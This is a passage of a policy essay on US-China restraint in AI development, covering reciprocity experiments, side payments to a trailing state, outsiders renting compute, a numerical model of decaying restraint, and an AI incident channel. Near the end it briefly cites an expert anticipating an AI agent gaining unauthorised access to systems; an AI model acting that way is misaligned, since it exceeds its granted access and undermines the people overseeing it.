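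Applying these experimental results to states is a large extrapolation. The students played anonymously for small sums, whereas governments respond to each other largely for strategic reasons. A cancelled training run is also harder to see than a gift, so a weak response to restraint might only mean that the other side didn't notice it.

To test the prediction, we could compare how a state responded to another state's gifts with how it responded to that state's restraint, when both were equally visible and required similar sacrifices. If the responses were similar, the laboratory result would not apply to states. States that want more reciprocity could combine gifts with restraint, for example by sharing safety research when they announce a pause, though no experiment has tested this with AI.

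The students also punished each other more under maintenance. States do retaliate over AI. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. But we can infer little from this dispute about whether a state would punish another for developing AI too fast, because export controls harm a particular rival, whereas free riding harms everyone.

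### Paying the country that is behind

A trailing state will probably want something in return for an equal pause, because a pause preserves the leader's advantage. This follows from Roussel and colleagues' model, in which the trailing state expects 0.10 from a mutual pause and 0.18 from racing alone. The leader expects 0.90 if both pause and 0.57 if the trailing state races.

A side payment could therefore benefit both states. If the leader paid slightly more than 0.08 for as long as the trailing state paused, that state would do better by pausing, and the leader would still have almost 0.82. The payment would leave the leader better off, whereas carrying out a threat to resume racing would not.

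China wants advanced chips, but paying it in chips would improve its chances in the race and so change the calculation that made the payment worthwhile. Tariff cuts would not directly improve its chances, and the two governments have already proposed cuts on about $30 billion of each other's goods, though they have not linked those cuts to AI.

States already make trade concessions to each other, so the incentive to offer concessions should apply to real states better than the exact numbers, which depend on rough estimates of the risk. The prediction would be contradicted if the trailing state accepted an equal pause without any concession, unless that state feared catastrophe much more than is assumed in the model.

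Fairness could be another obstacle. In Helland and colleagues' experiment, a leader's credible promise increased the group's contributions only if the leader did not gain disproportionately. Amodei called for a slowdown but also wanted the United States to keep its lead and tighten export controls on China. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called his proposal a "Cold War playbook". A country that asks a rival to slow down while cutting off its access to chips should expect this kind of response, even if it sincerely fears the technology.

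### Two countries and everyone else

Trump suggested in November that no other country was close to the United States and China in AI. If he is right, the two could remove much of the present danger by themselves, and each would have only one rival to watch. But the longer they held back, the more other countries could catch up. We should expect those countries to expand their AI programmes during a US-Chinese pause, and the United States and China to demand that they join it or face penalties.

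Models of public goods support the first part. In the eleven-country example, outsiders stopped contributing when three or four countries began to match one another. An outsider in AI might gain even more, since it could take the lead as well as enjoy the added safety. But if other countries were racing mainly because the two leaders were, a pause by the leaders could lead them to slow down too. The prediction would be wrong if third countries slowed down, or at least did not speed up, although nobody had threatened or paid them.

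Outsiders can also weaken a pause by renting out their computers. The American restrictions of November covered overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. If two countries counted only the machines on their own territory, each could keep its promise and still train larger models abroad. An agreement would therefore have to count computing power by who uses it.

### How fast could restraint fade?

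Each side will miss some of what the other gives up, and may return slightly less than it sees. Suppose both begin with 100 units of restraint and revise their efforts at regular reviews. If each sees 0.9 of what the other did and matches 0.9 of what it sees, then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the restraint survives each review. After five reviews, the share left is

0.81⁵ ≈ 0.35.

| Reviews | Each sees everything and matches 0.9 | Each sees 0.9 and matches 0.9 | The same, plus 10 units whatever the other does |
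|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 81 | 91 |
| 2 | 81 | 66 | 84 |
| 3 | 73 | 53 | 78 |
| 5 | 59 | 35 | 69 |
| 10 | 35 | 12 | 58 |

Neither side cheats in this example, and each may feel it has been nearly as generous as the other. Better inspection helps, but even perfect inspection leaves only 59 units after five reviews. In the last column, each side adds 10 units of restraint that don't depend on the other, and the total levels off at about 53. With 19 units, it would stay at 100, because 81 + 19 = 100. An unconditional minimum could therefore protect an agreement from errors that would otherwise build up.

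How often states review their commitments also affects how quickly restraint declines. If restraint falls to 35 percent after five reviews, the decline takes five years with annual reviews but only 15 months with quarterly ones. States need to monitor each other constantly to catch cheating early, but they may do better to revise their commitments rarely.

The figures of 0.9 are only illustrative. The evidence of decay comes from individuals in the laboratory and groups of borrowers in Sierra Leone. States might avoid decay because they can negotiate explicit levels of restraint and have strategic reasons to match in full. Most countries' Paris targets did become stronger, though these were promises, not cuts. If AI restraint lasted through several reviews with imperfect inspection, no penalties and no fixed minimum, the decay prediction would be wrong. If the prediction is right, restraint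 should recover when leaders meet to renew it and slip again between meetings.

Observers will also sometimes mistake compliance for a breach. For example, they might think a data centre is training a new model when it is serving customers. Players in noisy prisoner's dilemmas often waited for a second defection before they retaliated, and states might do the same if they could tell accidents from cheating.

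The new incident channel could help with this, although the two governments did not create it to monitor restraint. Paul Triolo, a China specialist, told VOA he expects that one reason to use it would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. He says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other.

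A call alone would prove little, since a government that cheated would also claim the breach was an accident. Company reports that the other side could check would make the explanation more believable. States with such a channel should then be slower to retaliate after a first apparent breach. If they retaliated as quickly as states without one, the channel would not be reassuring them enough to make waiting worthwhile.
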